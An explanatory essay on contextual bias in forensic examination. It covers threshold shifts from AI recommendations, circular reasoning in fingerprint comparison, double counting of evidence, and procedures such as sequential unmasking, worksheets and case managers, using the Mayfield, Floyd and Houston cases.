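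In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for this kind of change in people who use AI advice. They had 290 British adults judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, prepared with the language model GPT-4 and correct 70 per cent of the time. One of these three received only the recommendation, another also received an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the third also received tools for exploring other readings of the words. The fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

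The three groups given a recommendation needed less evidence than people working alone to say that a theme was present. The estimated drop was 0.19 standard deviations for a bare recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with the explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in the ability to tell real themes from false ones, so a company that tested such a system only for accuracy would have missed this drop.

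It is less clear whether the shift did harm, because the people working alone were very cautious. Their threshold was about 1.16 on a scale where zero means that someone is equally prone to both kinds of mistake, so the recommendations moved people towards zero. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the people working alone, but its estimated drop of 0.09 was about half that of the group with a bare recommendation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that recommendations lower the threshold than that withholding them prevents this. The group that explored the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation.

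Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to context as novices, because participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it but shifted their thresholds just as much. But all the participants were lay people, and nobody's job or liberty depended on their answers.

### Finding the reference in the trace

An examiner reasons in a circle when they see features in the trace because the reference has them, then count the agreement as evidence of a match, as the FBI's examiner did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

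Suppose a fingerprint trace is clear at six places and smudged at four, and agrees with an innocent suspect's print at three of the clear places by chance. An examiner who reads the smudged places while looking at the suspect's print may find that all four agree, making seven agreements out of ten. The four extra agreements are worthless as evidence, because the examiner would have found them with anyone's print.

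Circular reasoning changes the similarity score and leaves the threshold where it was. If it adds half a point to the scores of different-source pairs and nothing to those of same-source pairs, which mostly agree already, the imaginary examiner with a threshold of 2.0 makes false identifications 6.7 per cent of the time, while correct identifications stay at 50 per cent. This is worse than lowering the threshold to 1.5, which produced more correct identifications. It can happen even to an examiner who truthfully says that their standards never change.

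*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) found that examiners often revise the features they have marked on a trace once they see the reference. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that examiners were much more likely to change unclear features than clear ones, and that the features they added or deleted tended to be ones other examiners had not marked consistently. Circular reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would careful correction, since unclear features most need a second look. Researchers cannot separate the two explanations by counting the changes unless they also know what the finger really looked like.

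Some laboratories could at least show which features an examiner noticed only with the reference print's help. In the fingerprint software described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, examiners mark these features in blue, so a reader can see how much of a match depends on them. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

Context can bias judgements of video and audio as well as of fingerprints and DNA profiles. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a witness who watches security footage and is asked, "Is this person X?" The witness looks for X, whereas an open question would have made them consider who was there. Likewise, jurors who read a transcript before they hear a muffled recording are likely to hear the transcript's words in it.

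### Searching for support

Context also influences which evidence people collect. Dror describes a crime scene investigator who has heard that a suicide was a homicide, and so may not collect the items that point to suicide. An interviewer who believes that a child was abused may ask leading questions and get the expected answers.

Selective searching can make a false belief look well supported even when every finding is correct. Dror gives the example of a police officer who expects to find drugs on black teenage boys and therefore stops more of them. Suppose one in ten teenagers in each of two groups carries drugs, and the police stop 300 from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find drugs on about 30 teenagers in the first group and about 10 in the second. An officer who remembers the finds but forgets the number of stops will conclude that the first group is three times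 as likely to carry drugs, and will stop even more of its members.

If a low threshold or circular reasoning leads to a mistake about a fingerprint, a later examiner can look at the print again and correct it. A second opinion may not correct the effects of selective searching, because nobody can re-examine an item that the investigator left at the scene.

But this is also when examiners most need context. Curley and colleagues cite the forensic scientists Norah Rudin and Keith Inman, who argue that an examiner who knows nothing about a case may run tests that answer the wrong question. Bruce Budowle and colleagues make a similar point about cases with far more samples than a laboratory can test, where somebody has to decide which ones matter. These are strong arguments for giving context to the person who chooses the tests, but they don't show that the person who interprets the results needs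 the same information.

### Cascades and snowballs

Dror uses two terms for the spread of bias from one person to others. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people, as when a crime scene investigator learns that the suspect has a criminal record and tells the fingerprint examiner. In a bias snowball, each person who is influenced adds something new. For example, an eyewitness picks out the suspect, and this influences the DNA analyst. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result, which looks like separate confirmation. Influence can also be circular, as when a prosecutor asks a laboratory to reconsider its wording.

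The legal system relies on several people checking the same accusation. If three independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them, but if the later checkers adopt the first one's answer, one in ten gets through. In April 2024, according to Dror, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second examiner had verified a firearms conclusion, because that examiner had known what it was.

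Opportunities for a cascade are common. Dror cites research which found that over 40 per cent of formal requests for fingerprint examinations included the suspect's criminal history. It is much harder to say how much bias accumulates. Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022), in *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias*, found that minor biases early in an investigation can grow into large ones by the final finding of guilt, but they relied on simulations where no experiments existed. Bias can grow this way because overstatements multiply. If three experts each overstate their evidence by a factor of two, the combined case against the suspect is overstated by a factor of eight.

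According to Curley and colleagues, a study of real firearms cases by Kerstholt and colleagues found that the second examiner was more likely than the first to conclude that the gun had fired the bullets. Kerstholt and colleagues had expected the first examiner to be more biased, because that person knew more about the case.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Counting evidence twice can badly mislead a jury, and the size of the error is easiest to see with odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the existing odds of guilt by its likelihood ratio.

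Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty start at 1 to 1,000. A fingerprint comparison supports a common source by 50 to 1, and a confession supports guilt by 20 to 1. Together they multiply the odds by 1,000, which makes them even. Now suppose the examiner knows about the confession, includes it without saying so, and reports the fingerprint evidence as 1,000 to 1. The court hears the report, then hears the confession and multiplies by 20 again, which brings the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of guilt.

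| | Starting odds | Examiner's report | Confession | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner considers only the prints | 1 to 1,000 | 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Examiner absorbs the confession | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The probability of guilt has risen from 50 to 95 per cent without any new evidence. The example assumes that whoever left the print is guilty. In a real case the suspect may have touched the object innocently, so the court would need further evidence to infer guilt from the source of the print. The example also assumes that the confession and the print are independent of each other once we know whether the suspect is guilty.

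The examiner's figure of 1,000 to 1 is a fair summary of the two pieces of evidence together, but the court takes it for a summary of one. If the examiner disclosed that the figure included the confession, the court could divide by 20 to correct it, but an examiner who was influenced by the confession without noticing cannot disclose this.

The wrongful rape conviction of Josiah Sutton seems to have involved double counting in both directions. Curley and colleagues report that the victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of a DNA mixture, and that the DNA result may then have influenced the victim's testimony. The jury treated the identification and the DNA result as independent evidence.

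### The argument for letting examiners know

The strongest argument for giving examiners context is that the context is usually true and so makes them more accurate. Curley and colleagues point out that fingerprint experiments often use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, while in real casework the suspect is the source more often than not.

If nine in ten suspects are the source, lowering the imaginary examiner's threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 raises the share of correct answers from 55 to 72 per cent. If only one in ten is the source, the same change reduces it from 93 to 91 per cent. An examiner who could tell which situation they were in would get more answers right by adjusting the threshold to suit it.

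Some of Curley and colleagues' other arguments are weaker. They suggest that context need not do harm, because serious crimes produced more matches without affecting accuracy. But false matches can increase greatly while accuracy stays the same, as the thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 show. They also suggest that context makes examiners more consistent, since the original analysts in the Georgia rape case agreed with one another while the seventeen analysts who did not know the story disagreed. But people who have heard the same story may well agree more, and their agreement is not evidence that they read the DNA more accurately.

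Undark's *Forensic science's identity crisis* (2025) compares the examiner with a doctor, whose knowledge of a patient's family history may lead to the right diagnosis or the wrong one. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how their roles differ. A doctor makes the final diagnosis and should use everything that bears on it, whereas a fingerprint examiner contributes one part of a case to a jury that will hear about any confession anyway.

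Using context may make examiners more accurate but courts less accurate, a conflict Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. He tested it with a Bayesian network, a model of how events change the probability of other events. In his simplified legal system, an eyewitness identifies 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the eyewitness and the fingerprint examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the eyewitness does not identify the suspect or the examiner excludes them. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprints are inconclusive, the court convicts 50 per cent of the time.

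Thompson then lowered the examiner's thresholds for declaring a match and for declaring an exclusion by the same amount. He gave one point for a correct verdict, minus one for acquitting a guilty person and minus ten for convicting an innocent one. The last three columns show the total score per 100 suspects for different shares of guilty suspects.

| Match and exclusion thresholds | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | 10% guilty | 50% guilty | 90% guilty |
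|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 and 1.75 | 53.2% | 0.6% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 and 1.25 | 62.4% | 1.6% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 1.75 and 0.00 | 76.4% | 8.1% | 15 | 32 | 49 |

In Thompson's analysis, lower thresholds always made a conviction weaker evidence of guilt. But when 90 per cent of suspects were guilty, they produced the best total score, because the many additional guilty people convicted outweighed the few additional innocent ones. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents the analysis as an answer to the defenders of context but omits this result, which partly supports them.

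Thompson lowered the thresholds for every suspect, whereas defenders want examiners to do so only when other evidence points to guilt. In this model, lowering them only after an eyewitness identification would produce the same convictions, because the court acquits everyone the eyewitness does not identify.

A better objection concerns the exclusion threshold. When the thresholds fall from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, about nine-tenths of the rise in wrongful convictions comes from innocent people whose prints the examiner would previously have excluded but now calls inconclusive. That part of the rise depends on the assumption that an inconclusive result leaves a 50 per cent chance of conviction. A court that treated inconclusive results as a reason to acquit would convict far fewer innocent people, though still more than with strict thresholds.

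Thompson answers the 90 per cent case without relying on the model. Examiners learn about the other evidence from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted, so examiners are badly placed to judge which suspects are probably guilty. Weighing the whole case is also the jury's job. And the higher score comes with an increase in innocent suspects' risk of conviction, from 0.6 to 8.1 per cent. The legal scholar Edward Cheng argues that courts should keep this risk low even if they convict fewer guilty people. Thompson's first point seems the most important, because the argument for using context holds only if examiners can tell how much weight that context deserves.

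### Bias from information the examiner needs

Keeping confessions and criminal records away from examiners would not remove every source of bias, because examiners need some of the information that influences them. A fingerprint examiner must see the reference print to compare it with the print from the scene, but this makes circular reasoning possible. The examiner may use the reference to interpret unclear details in the scene print, then count those details as evidence of a match.

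Background facts can both help and mislead an examiner. Thompson gives the example of a shoe that the police collected six months after someone left a print at a crime scene. The examiner needs to know about the delay, since six months of wear changes a sole. But the examiner could also use the delay to explain away any difference between the shoe and the print, including one that ought to clear the suspect.

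Dror advises weighing how relevant information is against how strongly it might bias the examiner. Examiners should receive information that is highly relevant and only slightly biasing, while a laboratory might withhold information that is barely relevant and very suggestive. This doesn't settle how to handle information that is both indispensable and suggestive, such as the reference material.

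The order in which people see contextual information can change their judgement. Dror illustrates this with an ambiguous symbol printed between an A and a 14. People who read from the left tend to see a B, and people who start from the 14 tend to see a 13. Both groups end up with the same information, but what they saw first affects how they read the rest.

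## Sequential unmasking: fixing the order of information

Sequential unmasking requires an examiner to study the trace and write down what it shows before learning about the suspect. Its main purpose is to prevent circular reasoning. It started with DNA in 2008, and later versions extended it to other comparisons and then to expert decisions in general.

### The 2008 procedure for DNA mixtures

In December 2007 a group of forensic scientists, academics and lawyers met in Washington to discuss how analysts' expectations affect DNA results. Eleven of them signed the resulting letter, *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008). Under their procedure, a case manager who knows the case file chooses the tests, and an analyst who knows neither the details of the case nor any reference profile interprets the results.

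Suppose that a swab from a rape victim produces peaks at lengths 12, 14 and 16 at one place in the genome. Before seeing anyone's profile, the analyst records these three versions of the DNA and notes that two people seem to have contributed and that the test is unlikely to have missed a version, because all the peaks are tall. The analyst also lists which versions would include or exclude a person, so that anyone with a 17, for example, would be excluded.

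The analyst then opens the profile of the victim, whose DNA is expected in the sample. The victim has a 12 and a 14, so the 16 came from the other contributor. He must have a 16 together with a 12, a 14 or a second 16, and the analyst writes down these three possibilities.

The analyst next calculates what share of people would fit, still without seeing any suspect's profile. Suppose that 10 per cent of the copies in the population are 12s, 20 per cent are 14s and 10 per cent are 16s. Then 2 per cent of people have a 12 and a 16, 4 per cent have a 14 and a 16, and 1 per cent have two 16s, for a total of 7 per cent. The analyst records this figure before looking at the suspect's profile and checking whether it is on the list.

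Now suppose the suspect has a 16 and a 17. This procedure excludes him. An analyst who had seen his profile at the start might have decided that his 17 was present but not detected. But if a 17 can go undetected, so can any other version, and then everybody with at least one 16 fits, which is 19 per cent of the population. An analyst who includes the suspect on this ground and still reports 7 per cent overstates the evidence by a factor of 2.7. With the same numbers at five places in the genome, the overstatement would be nearly 150-fold. Krane and colleagues warned that bias can make reported statistics misleading, and this is one way it can happen. If the analyst had recorded at the start that a missed version was likely, the suspect would have been included, but with the correct figure of 19 per cent.

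Krane and colleagues accepted that analysts need some information about a case. For example, the material a stain is on may determine how to extract the DNA. They also pointed out that laboratories already interpret traces without a reference when they have no suspect and search a database instead, so the procedure is feasible.

### Whether to act before measuring the problem

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the reading of a trace. But he wrote that nobody knew how often it did, so if laboratories adopted sequential unmasking, they would not know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, then reviewed eight studies that supporters had cited as evidence of bias. Four had tested only students, and one was a reanalysis of two of the others. Of the remaining three,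 two small experiments on fingerprint examiners had found an effect and a study of 180 mental health experts had not.

In 2007 Beat Schiffer and Christophe Champod had 48 forensic science students analyse fingerprint traces, and found that neither a known print nor a case story changed their analysis. This counts against the idea behind sequential unmasking that seeing the reference distorts the reading of the trace, although students in an exercise may behave differently from examiners working on a case with a suspect.

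Krane and colleagues replied that Ostrum had dismissed some of the evidence too quickly. The twelve "college students" in Larry Miller's 1984 handwriting experiment were part-time students who had all finished training as document examiners, and four had already qualified to testify in court. Miller gave six of them three forged cheques, one suspect's handwriting and suggestive information about the case. Four wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures, one was undecided and one was right. The other six received the same cheques with handwriting from three suspects and no case information, and all six correctly cleared every suspect.

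That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the groups differed both in what they had heard and in how many suspects they had to consider. The result is evidence for shielding examiners and for giving them several candidates. Miller did not vary the order in which the groups saw the material, so the study did not test sequential unmasking.

Krane and colleagues also argued that laboratories should not wait for proof, because the procedure had "virtually no cost" and a guilty verdict requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is persuasive for the simple step of writing down the analysis before opening the reference, but less so for the whole scheme, since their first letter had warned that laboratories might eventually need to reorganise and build an "information firewall" to stop case managers from leaking details to analysts.

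### Limits on changing the first reading

The 2008 letter did not explain what should happen when an analyst sees the reference and wants to revise the record. Itiel Dror and six colleagues, four of whom had signed that letter, addressed this in 2015 by proposing linear sequential unmasking (LSU). It covers comparisons in general, including fingerprints, firearms and handwriting. The examiner analyses the trace alone and records the findings and how confident they are in them, as a score or in words. LSU then places a "balanced restriction on the changes that are permitted" (quoted in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*).

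If examiners could change anything in their first analysis, they could mark a few features, look at the suspect's print, and then add whatever features made the crime-scene mark agree with it. The record would show the additions, but examiners would reach the same conclusion as they would without the procedure.

A complete ban on changing the first analysis would force examiners to ignore real features they noticed only after seeing the reference. It would also give them a reason to write a vague first analysis, or to mark every doubtful speck as a possible feature, to avoid leaving out anything they might need later. Such a record would not serve its purpose because it would fit many different fingers.

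The 2015 proposal therefore makes an examiner's freedom to revise a judgement depend on how confident they said they were in it. An examiner who was unsure about a feature may reasonably revise their judgement of it. A change to a confident judgement deserves more scrutiny, such as a review by a second examiner who doesn't know what the first one concluded. A laboratory could also forbid such changes.

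In the Mayfield case, a ban on changes would have preserved the FBI examiner's first reading of the five features he later changed, and that reading was right for four of them. Under the confidence rule, he could have changed all five if he had rated them as doubtful. If he had rated them as certain, the changes would have gone to another examiner, who might have stopped the error.

That leaves a loophole, because an examiner who wants more freedom can rate every feature as doubtful. A laboratory could partly close it by comparing how often each examiner does this, or by not accepting a definite match based on a trace full of doubtful features.

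To support limiting changes, Dror and his colleagues cited an FBI study in which erroneous identifications often involved substantial revisions made after the examiner had seen the reference. But revisions are common, so we can't tell how strongly they indicate an error without comparing how often they occur in correct and incorrect conclusions.

### Ordering information when there is nothing to compare

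LSU assumes that there is a trace and a reference. Pathologists examining a body and investigators at a crime scene usually have no reference to hide. They have many kinds of information at once, such as injuries, medical records and witness accounts, and must consider them in some order. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, proposed that experts choose this order deliberately, because the order can affect their decisions.

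LSU-E orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the expert towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning varies from one expert to another. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. The expert starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, and leaves out irrelevant information. A pathologist would examine the body before reading the dead person's medical history. In Dror's example, a detective should watch the camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said.

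Besides reducing bias, LSU-E should make experts more consistent, because two people who read the same file in different orders may disagree for that reason alone. It also makes their reasoning easier to check. According to slides from the US National Academies on forensic pathology, pathologists need context, but they should decide which context to use, justify the choice and be open about it, instead of appealing to their training and experience.

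The criteria can favor different orders, however. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional sexual abuse case. The file held a video of the police interview, a word-for-word transcript and the suspect's written statement. Nineteen psychologists would have started with the transcript, then the video, then the suspect's statement. Sixteen would have started with the video, then the transcript, then the suspect's statement. The rest chose other orders or none.

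Otgaar and colleagues thought that LSU-E favoured the video because it is the original record and a transcript may contain mistakes. Some psychologists replied that the child's visible emotions might sway them. This objection seems weaker given other research, which found that people are more inclined to believe a sad child whether they watch, hear or read the interview. Still, experienced experts disagreed about how biasing the video was, and LSU-E has no formula for settling such disagreements or weighing one criterion against another.

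### The worksheet, applied to the Mayfield case

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns LSU-E into a worksheet. For each piece of information, the user enters what it is and where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and describes how to limit its influence. High ratings are bad, so the worksheet rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance. The table applies the worksheet to the Mayfield case, using the paper's suggested ratings for each kind of information.

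| Information | Source | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the plastic bag | Spanish police | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and record it before anything else |
| Ranks and scores of the database candidates | FBI search software | 4 | 4 | 3 | Have another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates; reveal the ranks after the examiner has judged them |
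| Mayfield's print | FBI files | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show it only when the record of the trace is complete |
| The first examiner's conclusion | Colleagues | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the verifier |
| Mayfield's religion and legal work | FBI investigators | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |

An examiner who changes a conclusion after learning the candidates' ranks has to record and justify the change, as with LSU. The unclear parts of the trace might deserve a subjectivity rating above 3, since Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest up to 5 for a poor sample.

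They also suggest that a laboratory could withhold anything rated above a cut-off, though they don't specify the values. A single cut-off would not work, because Mayfield's print and his religion have the same ratings for biasing power and subjectivity in the table, but the examiner cannot do the comparison without the print. Any cut-off therefore has to depend mainly on relevance, with the other two ratings determining the order of what remains.

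Whoever fills in the worksheet has to read the information first, so an examiner who rates a confession 5 for biasing power already knows about the confession. Quigley-McBride and colleagues prefer that a case manager fill in the worksheet before the file reaches the examiner, but they also allow examiners to do it themselves. That can improve the record, but it can't undo what the examiner has read.

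Some of the ratings also rest on weak evidence. The worksheet suggests a 5 for knowing that a result is crucial to a case, based on the Georgia DNA study, which had no random assignment. The last row of the table would probably have mattered only when the Spanish police objected, because the first examiners did not know Mayfield's religion. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the US research centre that funded the worksheet, attributes the analysts' conclusions to Mayfield's religion and legal work. This goes well beyond what the Inspector General found.

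### The video of George Floyd's death

George Floyd died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. The pathologist who performed the autopsy declined to watch the widely shared video first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, cited this decision to argue that hiding the wrong information can have disastrous consequences. Investigators of a death in custody, they wrote, should start from the circumstances and never set them aside. They thought it would be better to mask the race of the dead person or the assailant.

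Their disagreement with LSU-E is smaller than it may seem. Dror and Kukucka say they had discussed the Floyd case and accepted that unmasking in sequence could impede some investigations of deaths in custody. The video is also highly relevant and more objective than a witness's account, so under the LSU-E criteria its biasing power is the only reason to delay it.

Dissection changes the body, so a pathologist who watches the video only after the autopsy may be unable to repeat the examination. The circumstances of a death can also affect which tissues a pathologist examines and which samples they keep. Floyd's autopsy found no obvious injury to his airway but did find fentanyl and heart disease, so the body alone was a poor guide to what had happened. This is a good reason to watch the video early whenever the first examination is hard to repeat. A fingerprint examiner can wait to see the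 reference print because the trace will still be there to re-examine.

Freeman and Strömmer wanted to add counterfactual reasoning to LSU-E. An investigator would ask how likely Floyd was to have died suddenly from fentanyl and heart disease if nobody had restrained him. They argued that the less likely this is, the more likely it is that the restraint killed him.

This also requires the risk of death under restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that one man in a million in Floyd's state of health would die suddenly in any given nine minutes, and that one in 10,000 would die if restrained as he was. Then 99 per cent of the deaths under restraint would not have happened without it. If the risk under restraint were also one in a million, restraint would explain none of the deaths, even though a death without restraint would be just as unlikely as in the first case. Freeman and Strömmer also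 treat the explanations as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, but heart disease and restraint can act together.

They proposed a similar exercise for finding biasing information. The investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large black man kneeling on a slight, handcuffed white woman who has a prescription for fentanyl. If the investigator would then call the death a homicide without hesitation, the identities were affecting the judgement. This exercise could help people rate biasing power, but it relies on investigators guessing how they would have reacted, and people often don't notice what influences them.

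The worksheet paper, which Dror and Kukucka co-wrote a few months later, does not cite the letter, but it lists considering alternative hypotheses as one way to limit the influence of biasing information. This is close to what Freeman and Strömmer wanted.

### Experiments on the order of evidence

There is good evidence that order affects judgement. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the probability of a military attack from reports by experts and friends. Their estimates were higher when the first report came from an expert and confirmed the attack. The shuffled lists of fingerprint candidates, described earlier, had a similar effect on working examiners. But these results show only that some orders mislead people. The case for LSU also requires that its own order leads to better answers.

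An older experiment suggests a possible disadvantage of LSU. Students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one, and the final verdict tended to follow the first. The students may have had steady opinions, or they may have felt committed to what they had already said. If writing down a judgement commits people to it, LSU would make examiners stick to their first reading of the trace, which is useful when that reading is sound but harmful when the trace is poor.

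The most direct test found no benefit from sequencing. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 volunteers, most with no experience in the field, to judge whether a man imprisoned for rape would reoffend. The volunteers used four questions from a standard scale that turns facts such as age and criminal record into a risk score. Everyone then learned that the correct score was below average, with a 12 per cent risk of a violent or sexual offence within five years. Finally, they said whether their own assessment would be lower, equal or higher.

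Some participants received only the facts needed for the scale. Others also read details chosen to make the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, either before using the scale or after getting its result. The table shows how many departed from the score, almost always upwards. The last column leaves out the 76 people who filled in the scale incorrectly.

| Extra details | Participants | Departed from the score | Departed, correct users only |
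|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 48% | 41% |
| Before the scale | 99 | 76% | 82% |
| After the scale | 103 | 72% | 76% |

In the full sample, the data were about 7.5 times as probable if sequencing had no benefit as if it had one. Among people who used the scale correctly, the ratio was 2.75, which is only weak evidence that sequencing had no benefit. The evidence that the extra details biased people was much stronger.

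Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected in a published commentary that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details instead of postponing them. They added that real assessors never learn the correct score, and that the experiment could not show how judgements changed along the way. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that excluding such details is often unrealistic in forensic psychology, where experts have little guidance on what is relevant and German law requires them to assess the individual case. They had given participants the correct score so that everyone started from the same point.

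Kukucka and Quigley-McBride are right that this was not a full test of LSU-E. But one group never saw the irrelevant details, and it stayed much closer to the score. The experiment therefore supports withholding irrelevant information and counts against merely delaying it. Participants did not have to record an assessment before seeing the extra details or justify changing it, so the experiment did not test LSU's restriction on changes, which distinguishes it from a simple reading order.

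*Blind to the Truth?*, a preprint, reports a similar result. Its 467 participants scored a victim's statement on four standard criteria and then judged whether it was credible. They received contextual information before the scoring, after it or not at all. The context did not affect the scores, but it strongly affected the final judgement, and receiving it after the scoring gave no protection against this effect.

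In both experiments, people did a structured task and then made a freer overall judgement, which the late information could still sway. This suggests that sequencing helps only when the first record constrains the final conclusion. The 2008 DNA procedure constrains it well, because the last step is to check the suspect's profile against a written list. A psychologist's overall impression of an offender is much less constrained. Neither experiment tested fingerprint or DNA examiners, so we can only infer how far this applies to their work.

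### What happened in laboratories

After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear procedure, in which the examiner finishes analysing the trace before turning to the reference. According to a passage that Dror quotes, this was at least partly a response to the Inspector General's finding of circular reasoning. The change shows that a large laboratory took the risk seriously, but it is hard to tell from it how many errors the procedure prevents. The Inspector General had recommended several reforms together, so any of them could have caused an improvement. Mistaken identifications also seldom come to light, so a long period without another known case would be weak evidence that the procedure works.

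Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU but that few had published first-hand accounts. They cited three, on insect evidence, firearms and bloodstain patterns. More recent work has applied the approach to detecting fake images made with AI, and another team used it to identify the victims of an air crash. Such reports can show that a procedure is workable in a particular kind of case. To show that it reduces errors, researchers would need to compare examiners' work with and without the procedure on items whose true source the researchers know.

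That would be a very large study. The fingerprint examiners in the accuracy test that Thompson analysed had a threshold that would produce false matches for about 15 in 10,000 different-source pairs. If LSU halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 31,000 different-source pairs under each procedure to detect the improvement reliably. They could use far fewer if they chose difficult pairs, where false matches are more common, but the result would then apply less well to ordinary casework.

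Courts may reward the procedure before anyone has done such a study. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to limit bias. They regard this as appropriate, and it is reasonable to trust an examiner more when the record shows what they saw before and after the reference. But jurors may also assume that the procedure lowers the error rate, which the experiments so far have not established.

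## Case managers and blind checking: controlling who knows what

Examiners who choose the order in which they see evidence have to read it all first, so sequential unmasking works best when someone else chooses. That person is the case manager, who reads the whole file, talks to the police and decides what to pass on. The examiner receives only what the examination requires and learns the rest later, if at all.

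The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas, which mainly serves the city's police, has published unusually detailed accounts of working this way. It opened in 2014 as an independent body after a scandal over the city's earlier forensic work. Itiel Dror trained its staff in July 2015, and by mid-December it had a fully staffed case management division. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, describes the arrangement. (Daubert is the 1993 Supreme Court decision that told judges to consider a method's error rate before admitting scientific evidence.)

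### One case from submission to report

Suppose a Houston police officer dusts a window frame after a burglary, lifts a print with tape and sticks it on a card. The officer takes the card to the police property room, where it gets a barcode. A case manager collects the card, enters the case in the laboratory's computer system and takes the card to the fingerprint section, where a supervisor assigns it to an examiner.

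The examiner decides whether the print is good enough to use and searches a regional database. The database returns candidates with identifying numbers instead of names. If one of them seems to match, the examiner saves an image of the screen and a second examiner checks the match. The supervisor looks up the name only after this check, then sends it to the officer as a lead. If the officer thinks the lead is worth pursuing, an examiner does a full comparison.

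Case managers deal with the detectives. They answer most questions themselves and send technical ones to a manager or supervisor, so the examiner rarely speaks to anyone with a theory of the case. On a newer request system, detectives can't see which examiner has their evidence. The chain of custody records who has handled the item.

The separation is incomplete, though. In most sections the computer system showed examiners the date, type and place of the offence, the names of the complainant and any suspect, and sometimes comments from officers. Officers also write on the packaging, and repackaging everything would take too long. The law review article adds that commercial laboratory software could not hide individual fields, which made sequential unmasking impossible. The burglary examiner worked without a name mainly because the police had no suspect. If they had arrested someone first,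 the name would probably have been on the screen. A chain of custody shows where the card went but not what each examiner knew, so a laboratory that wants to work out how a mistake happened needs a second log of what the case manager released, to whom and when.

Houston's sections differ in how much they withhold from analysts. Its toxicologists could once open the entire police file, but now they receive only barcoded tubes of blood and the type of offence, which they need because a death calls for extra tests. DNA analysts may still read the full report, because testing is expensive and they have to choose what to sample. If a victim says that her attacker left semen on the right shoulder of her shirt, the analyst should sample there. But the analyst may then interpret an ambiguous mixture knowing everything in the report. Under the 2008 procedure for DNA mixtures, the case manager would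 choose the sample, and the analyst would interpret the chart without having read the report.

### The test of task relevance

A case manager needs a rule for deciding what to pass on to the examiner. The usual one comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015), by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a short-lived body that advised the US Justice Department. Under this rule, information is task-relevant if the examiner needs it to draw a conclusion about the question at hand, from the physical evidence submitted, by correctly applying an accepted method. Information that supports a conclusion only in some other way, such as by making the suspect look guilty, is task-irrelevant even if it is true.

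*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, connects the test with conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent if, once we know a third, learning one would not change what we believe about the other. Here the third fact is whether the suspect's finger left the print. The case manager can ask whether, once we know that it did or didn't, a piece of information would still change how we expect the print to look.

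The surface that held the print passes this test. Suppose a ridge in the trace has a gap where the suspect's ridge is unbroken. If the suspect's finger left the print, such a gap might appear one time in 100 on clean glass but one time in five on wrinkled plastic. If another finger left it, suppose a gap would appear there half the time on either surface. The gap then counts against a match by 50 to 1 on glass but only 2.5 to 1 on plastic. An examiner who does not know the surface can't tell how much the gap matters.

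A confession fails the test because it doesn't help in interpreting the ridges. If the suspect's finger touched the glass, it would leave that gap in the ridges one time in 100 whether or not he later confessed. The confession does make it more likely that he was there, but the court will hear about it anyway.

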